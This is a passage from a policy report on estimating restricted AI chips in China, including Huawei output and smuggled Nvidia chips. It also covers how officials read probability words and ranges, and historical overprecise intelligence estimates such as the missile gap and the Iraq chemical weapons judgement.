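Later reports put Kessler's ceiling in doubt. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. That implies around 300,000 910Cs in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's limit of 200,000 for all of Huawei's AI chips. A year later, Somala and Bye estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If Kessler was right, output would have had to grow at least 7.5-fold in a year.

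Part of the gap may come from what each source counted. A 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, so a count of dies is twice a count of chips. Huawei can also assemble more chips than its Chinese suppliers have the capacity to manufacture, if it has stockpiled dies. Kessler's statement may have been accurate for one of these quantities and wrong for another.

"At most 200,000" is a stronger claim than a best estimate, though it sounds more cautious, because it rules out any higher number. An estimate of 150,000 with a 90% range of a factor of two either way (75,000 to 300,000) would have been harder to quote, but it would have included the figure that Bloomberg's report implies.

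The error mattered less for the comparison with Nvidia. Somala and Bye put Huawei about 25 times behind even with 1.5 million chips. With either count, an official would have reached the same conclusion about whether Huawei was close to Nvidia, but not about how many models Chinese companies could train without American chips.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have entered China illegally, so the best test of an estimate is whether new evidence fits it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

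Most of that width comes from one link, the number of chips each vendor sells in a year. The method multiplies this by the number of vendors selling banned chips in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which borrows the approach, uses 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 as a 90% range, and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor as a 95% range. The midpoints on a log scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which multiply to about 118,000. With both ranges converted to 90%, the uncertainties combine in quadrature to a factor of 6.3 either way, or 19,000 to 745,000 chips. That is close to the published CNAS range and almost exactly as wide as the specimen estimate. Chips per vendor contributes 86% of the variance, so a few real sales ledgers would improve the estimate far more than another survey of how many shops claim to sell the chips.

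Epoch AI extended the count to the end of 2025 and put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. One started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted from legitimate supply chains, discounted them for false allegations, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This method gave 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The other method, based on resale by vendors in China, gave 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

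| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap substantially, but this is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates share the mistake to some degree.

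The combined range is also narrower than either of the two it came from, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates. Averaging is reasonable if the estimates' errors are independent and so partly cancel. If one method is better but nobody knows which, an analyst should instead take each draw from one or the other at random. With equal weights, that gives a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

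The least certain input to the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, that implies a total of about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80%, and about 2.8 million at 10%.

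Documented shipments are far fewer than either estimate. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese universities and research institutions bought. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, these total about 500 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000, nearly a thousand times as many. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total because it counted only chips named explicitly in the records. An official who saw only the documented cases could conclude that smuggling was trivial.

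### The missing Megaspeed chips

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In one, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The defendant has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although in the indictment prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

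The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000 (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI recorded the 50,000 chips Nvidia did not find in its database as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

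Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and announced that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. If that is right, 39% of the alleged diversion disappears. Cutting the diversion estimate by the same share would lower it from 530,000 to about 320,000, still well inside its range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The real cut would be smaller, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. The wide range could accommodate the new information, but anyone who had reported "50,000 smuggled chips" would have had to withdraw the claim.

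Doubts remain about Nvidia's count, however. The company has not said how many chips it found in the additional warehouses, and two of the eight data centre operators that it told officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The missing chips had not necessarily been smuggled, but identifying them does not show where they were during the year before.

Electricity needs provide an independent check in some cases. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received the $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald notes that they would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. One little-known company is unlikely to have used so much of that capacity, which supports the allegation that the servers went elsewhere.

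### What 1.5 gigawatts hides

The largest public estimate of restricted chips in China, by Nanos and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, is more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. The equivalent number of H100s depends on whether this figure covers whole data centres or only the chips, as the earlier conversion showed, and also on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it does the work of about 2.5 H100s.

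| If the 1.5 gigawatts covers | All H100s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data centres | 1.1 million chips, 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 760,000 chips, 1.9 million H100-equivalents |
| The chips alone | 2.1 million chips, 2.1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million chips, 3.8 million H100-equivalents |

The same 1.5 gigawatts could therefore represent between 1.1 million and 3.8 million H100-equivalents. For the same power, a newer stock has fewer chips but more compute, so an official concerned with the number of smugglers and one concerned with the size of training runs would interpret the change in opposite ways.

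The public evidence behind the figure is a mismatch in trade records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for this trade. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for some of the gap. Nanos and colleagues argue that much of it must be AI hardware, because the servers involved average $350,000 to $450,000 each, too much for ordinary machines.

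The value visible in public trade statistics is estimated to be at least about $11 billion for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply about $31,000 a chip, which would raise the count to about 350,000. Both counts are well short of 1.5 gigawatts' worth of chips, so the rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

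The SemiAnalysis figure does not contradict the range for the end of 2025. If smugglers moved as much in 2026 as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, the total would now be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the bottom of the range that 1.5 gigawatts allows. The total could be at the top of that range only if smuggling had grown enormously. Until SemiAnalysis gives the mix of chips and explains what the power covers, readers cannot tell whether the two estimates agree.

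### Chips that never enter China

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries, which has generally been legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute." Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the total. The two estimates are compatible only because Epoch AI's leaves out chips rented abroad.

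Epoch AI treats the alleged cases as a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so the legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With 660,000 smuggled, Chinese companies would need to rent about 450,000 more for smuggling and renting together to reach 48% of the total. If smuggling was at the bottom of its range, they would need to rent about 820,000. A reader who remembers only "almost half" cannot tell how much was smuggled and how much was rented, and new export rules would treat the two quite differently.

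Renting inside China complicates estimates for individual companies too. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China that belong to a drone distributor, which acquired them from an arm of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an analyst who estimated the size of K3's training run from the chips that Moonshot owns would have missed some of the hardware available for it. The specimen estimate has the same gap.

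### Scoring the estimates

None of this shows how often published 90% ranges contain the truth. Measuring that would take a collection of estimates specific enough for later facts to prove wrong. Each would include the model's name, whether fine-tuning and synthetic data count, a median, a 90% range and the chance of exceeding a threshold. If the ranges were well judged, about 18 of 20 should contain the true figure, and if their errors were also independent, there would be only about a 4% chance of five or more misses. But estimates made by the same method share errors, so one bad assumption about utilisation could make all 20 ranges miss.

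Scores would also reveal an estimate that was too high even when its range was wide enough. Nesov's estimate for Opus 4.x is 3×10^26 FLOP. With a ±3x range, it implies a 95% chance that the run exceeded the 10^26 threshold. If the true figure was below 10^26, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90, where lower is better. A ±10x range implies a 78% chance and would score 0.61, and a ±31x range implies 70% and would score 0.49. Widening the range improves the score considerably, but all three scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by saying 50%, because the central estimate is three times the threshold.

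Outside estimates can be scored only if developers disclose the actual figures, and Anthropic's disclosure was too general to check most individual estimates. A compute figure for each model would be enough, even if it were rounded to the nearest factor of two and published a year late. McCandlish accepts that publishing such data puts developers at a competitive disadvantage but thinks the issue has become too important for secrecy. The figures should already exist for models sold in Europe, since the Commission's guidelines expect developers to document estimates accurate to within 30%.

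Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how companies allocate their compute, with outside evaluators working at the companies to check the numbers. These reports would help analysts estimate the share of chips used in the run, which is the link outsiders know least about and one of the two largest sources of error in the specimen estimate. A foreign company that publishes nothing would not take part, but analysts could base their estimate of its share on the practice of comparable companies instead of guessing.

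For smuggling, the equivalent of disclosure is a published audit. Nvidia could report how many Megaspeed chips it found, at which sites and when, and let the site operators confirm the report. Analysts could then replace the largest disputed entry in the smuggling estimates with a count. Completed prosecutions would likewise provide a count of the Supermicro servers. They would also show what share of a scheme investigators had known about before they caught it, a detection rate that Epoch AI had to borrow from tax evasion and fraud.

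## How readers take words, numbers and ranges

Even an accurate estimate can mislead a reader who misunderstands it. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro, but their written advice to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the advice, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show the harm vague wording can do. Researchers have since tested how people read such words and the numbers that might replace them.

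### What readers think "very likely" means

The largest test used sentences from the IPCC's climate reports. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design. Participants read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each one, they estimated the probability the sentence was meant to convey and the lowest and highest values it could mean. A random half saw the IPCC's table of terms and percentages alongside the sentences. The others saw the percentage inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

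In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's authors intended. When they read that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, most readers took this to mean a chance of around 70%, and only a small minority gave a figure above 90%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

When the sentence included the percentage, readers' estimates matched the IPCC's definitions more often and separated the four terms more clearly, and speakers of different languages agreed more. For the most extreme terms, the share of correct readings doubled, but from a low base. Across the four terms and both formats, between 16% and 48% of estimates matched the IPCC's definitions, so more than half the estimates for every term were wrong even with the percentage in the sentence. Some readers may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of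 the author's, and officials with firm views on Chinese AI might do the same with a compute estimate.

Another remedy is to redefine the terms to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American participants' everyday meanings of the four terms to set new boundaries between them. About 40% of the Australian and British estimates matched these boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Scales built this way were also easier to understand than those of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

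Defining probability terms by ordinary usage makes the extreme terms wide, so an analyst who is 95% sure has trouble conveying that with "very likely". Budescu recommends fitting the boundaries to readers' usage but always printing a range beside the term. Authors could narrow that range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)".

The IPCC was not persuaded at the time. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of its summaries for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms at the launch and that none "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because Sherman Kent's colleagues also raised no objection to "a serious possibility", though they took it to mean different odds.

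### How much accuracy the words lose

Standard verbal terms can be misread, and they also discard detail. Friedman and colleagues tested whether that detail was worth keeping, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave percentage chances for world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the band that a verbal scale would have put it in, then calculated how much worse its Brier score became. The table gives the average loss for all forecasters and for the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

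| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven official American bands, which are narrow at the ends | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven bands of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous because their scores were already close to zero. Someone who gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.0004. Rounding the 98% to 75%, the midpoint of the upper of two bands, raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The official American scale does much better than seven equal bands because it keeps narrow bands for near-certainties, where rounding worsens the best forecasters' scores most. Widening those bands to suit readers would bring back some of the loss, which is a good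 reason to print the number as well.

Using the official scale barely reduced most forecasters' accuracy. This supports standard wording, as long as readers know the bands. Suppose the right chance that the specimen run exceeded 10^25 FLOP is 92%. When a reader believes a chance f and the right chance is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². A reader who believes 92% can expect a score of 0.074. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 87.5%, the midpoint of the American band, can expect a score about 3% worse. If the reader takes it to mean 70%, as most people do when they read the IPCC's sentence, the expected score is about 66% worse. The 0.7% in the table is therefore the loss for a perfectly trained reader.

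The forecasters were volunteers predicting events that were on average 76 days away, whereas a compute estimate usually concerns something that has already happened and may never be confirmed. Feedback probably made the forecasters better at using fine distinctions than intelligence analysts, who rarely get any. Education and numeracy hardly predicted who benefited from precision, but working in a team and an hour of training did. When left to choose, forecasters gave multiples of five percentage points about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that rounding the specimen's 27% to 25% is a sensible compromise.

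### Whether a range costs trust

Analysts often leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically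 significant. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not.

The third experiment compared eight ways of writing that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not significantly reduce trust in it. Giving only the range did reduce trust, and so did "±99,000", although the plus-or-minus form did not significantly reduce it in the next experiment, on migration. Compute estimators who write "±3x" might do better to give both ends of the range. Adding "estimated" made no difference to trust, because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty. "Around" had no effect in the migration experiment. An official would probably read the specimen's single-figure briefing, "about 5×10^25 FLOP", as exact.

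An article on the BBC's site gave readers the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test during the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and did not significantly affect trust in its source. Saying that the number was uncertain, without giving a range, lowered trust in both the number and its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range did not significantly affect trust in either the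 number of current deaths or a forecast of the next week's deaths.

These experiments count against a briefing that only mentions "considerable uncertainty". They did not test standard terms such as "unlikely", which, unlike "it could be higher or lower", give readers at least a rough probability. Unchanged trust is not always a good result. Readers were right to go on trusting the BBC's figure because it was reliable, but an official whose trust in the specimen estimate stays the same after seeing its range has probably missed how weak the estimate is.

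Readers may fairly often miss how wide a range is. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving the width of the unemployment range for some participants and doubling it for others made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. People who do not know how accurate unemployment figures usually are cannot tell a wide range from a narrow one. Few officials know how accurate compute estimates usually are, so a briefing should tell them. It could say, for example, that the specimen's ±6.4x is a factor about twice as large as the ±3x that Epoch AI gives to its best-documented models.

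### What officials do with a percentage

The decision a government makes from an estimate matters more to it than trust in the estimate. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether people decide differently when risks are given in words or in percentages. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them American lieutenant colonels or colonels, and about 1,460 people recruited online. All of them read about a possible hostage rescue, and most also read about a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

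Percentages tended to make participants less willing to act. The researchers had been testing the fear that percentages would make shaky judgements look solid and push officials into acting. Among 199 officials who read only about the rescue, average support for the mission was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Online participants were also less willing to act when given numbers. Among the other 208 officials, who read all three stories, overall support for acting was slightly lower with numbers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

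Part of the effect may come from the percentages that the researchers chose. They described the chance that the rescue would harm civilians as 35% instead of "unlikely". A review of how people understand such terms, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at 16%. Readers who saw 35% may have thought the mission about twice as likely to harm civilians as those who saw the word. The mission's success also depended on a short chain of two steps. The hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in the compound and, if they were, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to get them out alive. Readers with the numbers could multiply them to get a 52% chance of success, which was harder to see from the words.

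For the specimen, an official who read "unlikely" as 16% would spend up to $16 million on an inquiry that could prevent a $100 million loss. One who read "27%" would spend up to $27 million. The percentage would make the official more willing to act than the word would, because the action in this case is to gather information.

Percentages did more harm when participants had to produce them. In the second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, because they chose extreme values more often. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers assumed different meanings for the words, and it was not significant among the better half of the officials. This is a reason to train the analysts who write percentages, not to keep percentages from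 readers.

The way an analyst phrases a question also affects the answer. In part of *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the 2025 study of 1,894 officials, some were asked for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was. For example, one version asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other asked the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. The study attributes this to officials' tendency to believe whichever version they read. An official asked whether a Chinese company passed 10^26 FLOP may therefore start with too high a figure. A briefing can counter this by giving both chances, 27% above the threshold and 73% below it.

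### Obama's fifty-fifty

Before the 2011 raid, President Obama summed up his advisers' differing estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound as fifty-fifty. If four advisers had said 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% (invented figures), their average would have been 69%, and a fifty-fifty summary would have discarded much of what they knew.

If Obama's decision rested on this probability, that loss did not change it. He authorised the raid while the doubt remained, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note, and someone willing to go ahead at 50% would also go ahead at 69%. The summary would have mattered if he had required, say, a 60% chance. It would also matter to a president who summarised every such set of estimates as a coin flip. If the advisers had said 10%, 20% and 40%, their average would be 23%, and calling that a coin flip could lead to a raid that their evidence did not justify.

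Obama was right to want one number, though, because averaging the advisers' probabilities loses nothing that a decision made that day could use. A 69% chance has the same consequences whether or not everyone agrees on it. Similarly, an analyst who thought independent and fully correlated errors equally likely could combine the specimen's 27% and 38% into a single 32% or 33%. Averaging the FLOP figures would hide important information, because a run of 10^25 and a run of 3×10^26 have different legal consequences. The disagreement between advisers is still worth reporting when there is time to wait, since it suggests that more evidence could change the probability.

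### Ranges that span orders of magnitude

Most of these findings concern percentages or ranges much narrower than those in compute estimates. The widest range in the trust experiments ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of nearly 13. That is wider than a ±3x range, which spans a factor of nine, so giving a range may well do little harm to trust in estimates for Epoch AI's best-documented models. The specimen's range spans a factor of almost 40, and a "Speculative" estimate at ±31x spans nearly 1,000. Ranges that wide could affect trust differently, and an official might dismiss the estimate altogether.

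A more serious difference is where the central figure lies. The 116,000 in the unemployment experiment was exactly at the midpoint of its range. The specimen's range is 8×10^24 to 3×10^26 FLOP, with a midpoint of about 1.5×10^26, which is three times the best estimate and above the 10^26 threshold. A reader who saw only the range and guessed the middle would conclude that the company had probably crossed the threshold.

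A reader who thought every value in the range equally likely would make a bigger mistake. About 68% of the range's width lies above 10^26, but the chance that the run was above that threshold is 27%. Drawing the range on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the value by ten, would mostly correct this. 30% of the bar would then lie above the threshold, so a reader who judged by eye would get close to the right answer. This wouldn't help officials who read the axis as an ordinary one, and none of these experiments used a logarithmic axis.

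The results on words and percentages carry over more easily, because the chance that a run crossed a legal threshold is an ordinary percentage, however wide the range behind it. An analyst can rely on them when writing "there is about a 25% chance that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP". To report the range itself, the analyst can give the central figure and describe the ends relative to the threshold, as "between about a twelfth of the threshold and three times it", but it is a guess that officials understand this better than powers of ten.

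### An experiment that would settle it

To test the four views with officials, researchers would need six versions of the specimen briefing: the single figure, the standard wording with a confidence rating, the range with its percentage, the scenarios, the range drawn on an ordinary axis, and the range drawn on a logarithmic axis. All six would have to be based on the same 27% chance that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the scenarios would need new probabilities that combine to 27%. The researchers would randomly assign each official one version and ask them to estimate the chance that the run crossed the threshold.

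Officials would then choose whether to buy either of two inquiries, one costing $20 million and the other $35 million. Either would prevent a $100 million loss if the run was above the threshold. At a 27% chance that it was, only the $20 million inquiry is worth buying. An official who takes "unlikely" to mean 16% would reject both, and one who reads the ordinary axis as showing 68% would buy both. The choices would show how often a format misleads people and in which direction.

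Each official should also read a second briefing about another company, with the same central estimate but a range of either ±3x or ±31x. The chance of passing 10^26 is 15% with the narrow range and 37% with the wide one, so an official who understands the width should reject both inquiries with the narrow range and buy either with the wide one. If the two groups chose alike, it would confirm that officials do not notice how wide a range is, as the unemployment experiment suggested of the public.

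The last task would test whether officials can do the arithmetic in a chained estimate. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments testing the hypothesis that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately with words than with numbers. The compute version would ask officials to convert the figure in their briefing into effective compute, with a range, using the sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency from the earlier example. Researchers could then compare how many officials answered correctly with each format.

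If half of officials chose correctly with one format and 65% with another, the researchers would need about 170 officials for each version, or roughly 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, since the 2025 study reached nearly twice as many through four military colleges. Most classes had participation rates above 90% because the colleges ran the surveys as part of their courses and officials received feedback on their own biases. But the study took nineteen sessions over eight years, so governments that want an answer soon would have to add the test to the training they already give.

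## Overprecise estimates that misled decisions

American officials have acted several times since the 1950s on chained estimates that turned out to be badly wrong. These cases show the consequences of such errors, which experiments on readers cannot. In most of them, some analysts wrote down how weak the evidence was, but the decision-makers received a figure or a statement without caveats. The Bay of Pigs is the exception, because the wording there was vague.

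### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many the Soviets would deploy and how soon, without direct evidence that they were preparing to deploy any.

U.S. intelligence agencies started with what Soviet industry could do. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) judged that the Soviets would probably have up to ten prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 500 missiles two or at most three years later. The agencies had defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles, a number they called arbitrary. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which replaced that estimate in 1958, judged that the Soviets would have the capacity for 500 by 1961 or 1962.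 In a footnote, the agencies explained that they had picked the number to illustrate that capacity, not to estimate stockpiles.

The number reached people who may never have seen the footnote. John Eisenhower, the president's son and then a White House staff officer, compared the agencies' estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* and wrote that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962. According to the CIA (1959), the agencies had agreed that the Soviets could feasibly reach 500 in two to three years. The Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by Lyndon Johnson, heard the earlier part of that range, with the emphasis on two years.

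The estimate that the Soviets "could have 500" missiles described capacity, and it may well have been right. To predict how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, the agencies had to add another link to the chain, an estimate of Soviet intentions. In February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to damage American bomber bases and missile sites, then judged which goal Soviet planners had chosen. They concluded that the Soviets would have 140–200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 and 350–450 in mid-1963. Air Force intelligence expected 640 by mid-1963. The agencies warned in the foreword that their calculations were "especially sensitive" to assumptions about the missiles' performance and the future size of American forces.

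The 140–200 range mainly reflects a disagreement, although it looks like a range of uncertainty. Army and Navy intelligence expected about 140, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force expected a number near 200. All of them thought a force above 200 unlikely, and none gave a probability for a force below 140.

The agencies then looked harder for direct evidence but found none. For a 1960 update, they could not establish a production rate or find an operational unit, so they inferred from the time elapsed and the success of the test flights that production had begun. In August 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they still could not positively identify any launch site except the test ranges. They offered three illustrative programmes that would give the Soviets 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The director of the CIA favoured 400,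 the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

| Estimate | ICBMs in mid-1961 | ICBMs in mid-1963 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 and 1958 | Up to 500 | | Soviet capacity |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | What Soviet planners would need |
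| August 1960 | | 200, 400 or 700 | Three illustrative programmes |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | | Belief that the Soviets had been building for several years |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | Launch sites identified |

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies were urgently reviewing their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961, which ran from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum the State Department has published. By then satellites had photographed much of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to 10–25 launchers. The low end assumed a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one other site, and the high end allowed for sites the agencies had missed. Air Force intelligence still put the number at about 50, but the true number was a handful.

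The agencies now thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better one. None of the three Soviet programmes they had projected the year before allowed for that, so even the smallest was too large. Their estimate of about 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles aimed at Europe barely changed, and they had far more evidence for it.

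Two cases would have served officials better than the February 1960 range: several hundred missiles by 1963 if the Soviets mass-produced their first ICBM, and far fewer if they waited. Officials could then have seen that the number depended on a single Soviet decision. Widening the range would have been a poor remedy. It spanned a factor of about 1.2 either side of 167 missiles. Extending it down to 10 would have required a factor of 17, which would have put the top at about 2,800 missiles, a number nobody believed.

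Politics also caused much of the damage. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and early in 1961 his administration sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. It kept expanding them after the gap had disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The agencies' estimates also matched their interests. The Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

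A count of a company's chips, like the count of missiles that Soviet factories could make, measures capacity rather than what was actually done. The specimen estimate accounts for the difference by including the share of the company's chips used in the run. Capacity estimates can also be too low, as the official ceiling on Huawei's output apparently was.

### Iraq: from a truck to a stockpile

In September 2002, shortly before a vote on war, several senators asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies circulated a first draft on 23 September, discussed it at an all-day meeting two days later and approved the final version on 1 October. They did not ask outside experts to review it. Within two weeks, Congress authorised the use of force.

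After the invasion of Iraq, the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the estimate of Iraq's weapons, and in 2004 it criticised what it called "layering". Analysts had built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty in the earlier ones. For example, the judgement that Iraq had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons traced back to intelligence about a tanker truck. The committee accepted that analysts often have good reason to build one judgement on another, as anyone who makes a chained compute estimate must.

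| Step | What analysts started from | What they concluded | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellite pictures of a distinctive tanker truck at ammunition depots | It was a decontamination vehicle, a possible sign of chemical weapons | It was a water truck, there in case of fire |
| 2 | The truck, cargo traffic, unusual guards and freshly levelled soil | Iraq was moving chemical munitions | Iraq was moving ordinary munitions |
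| 3 | Step 2 | Iraq had restarted production of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | The munitions dated from before the 1991 Gulf War |
| 4 | Step 3 | Iraq had 100–500 tons, much of it added in the last year | Iraq had no stockpile |

Analysts had reasons to doubt each step. In July 2002 the agency that interpreted the pictures noted that the truck resembled another type of vehicle, though it did not rule the truck out as a sign of chemical weapons. Levelling the soil is a common way to prevent fires at ammunition depots. The third step was doubtful even if the second was right, because the agencies believed that Iraq had kept some pre-1991 chemical munitions and could have been moving those. The agencies named the four agents because Iraq had made them before and, they thought, still could. Seven reports from human sources described new production, but analysts did not consider them highly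 reliable and told the committee that their judgement rested mostly on the pictures.

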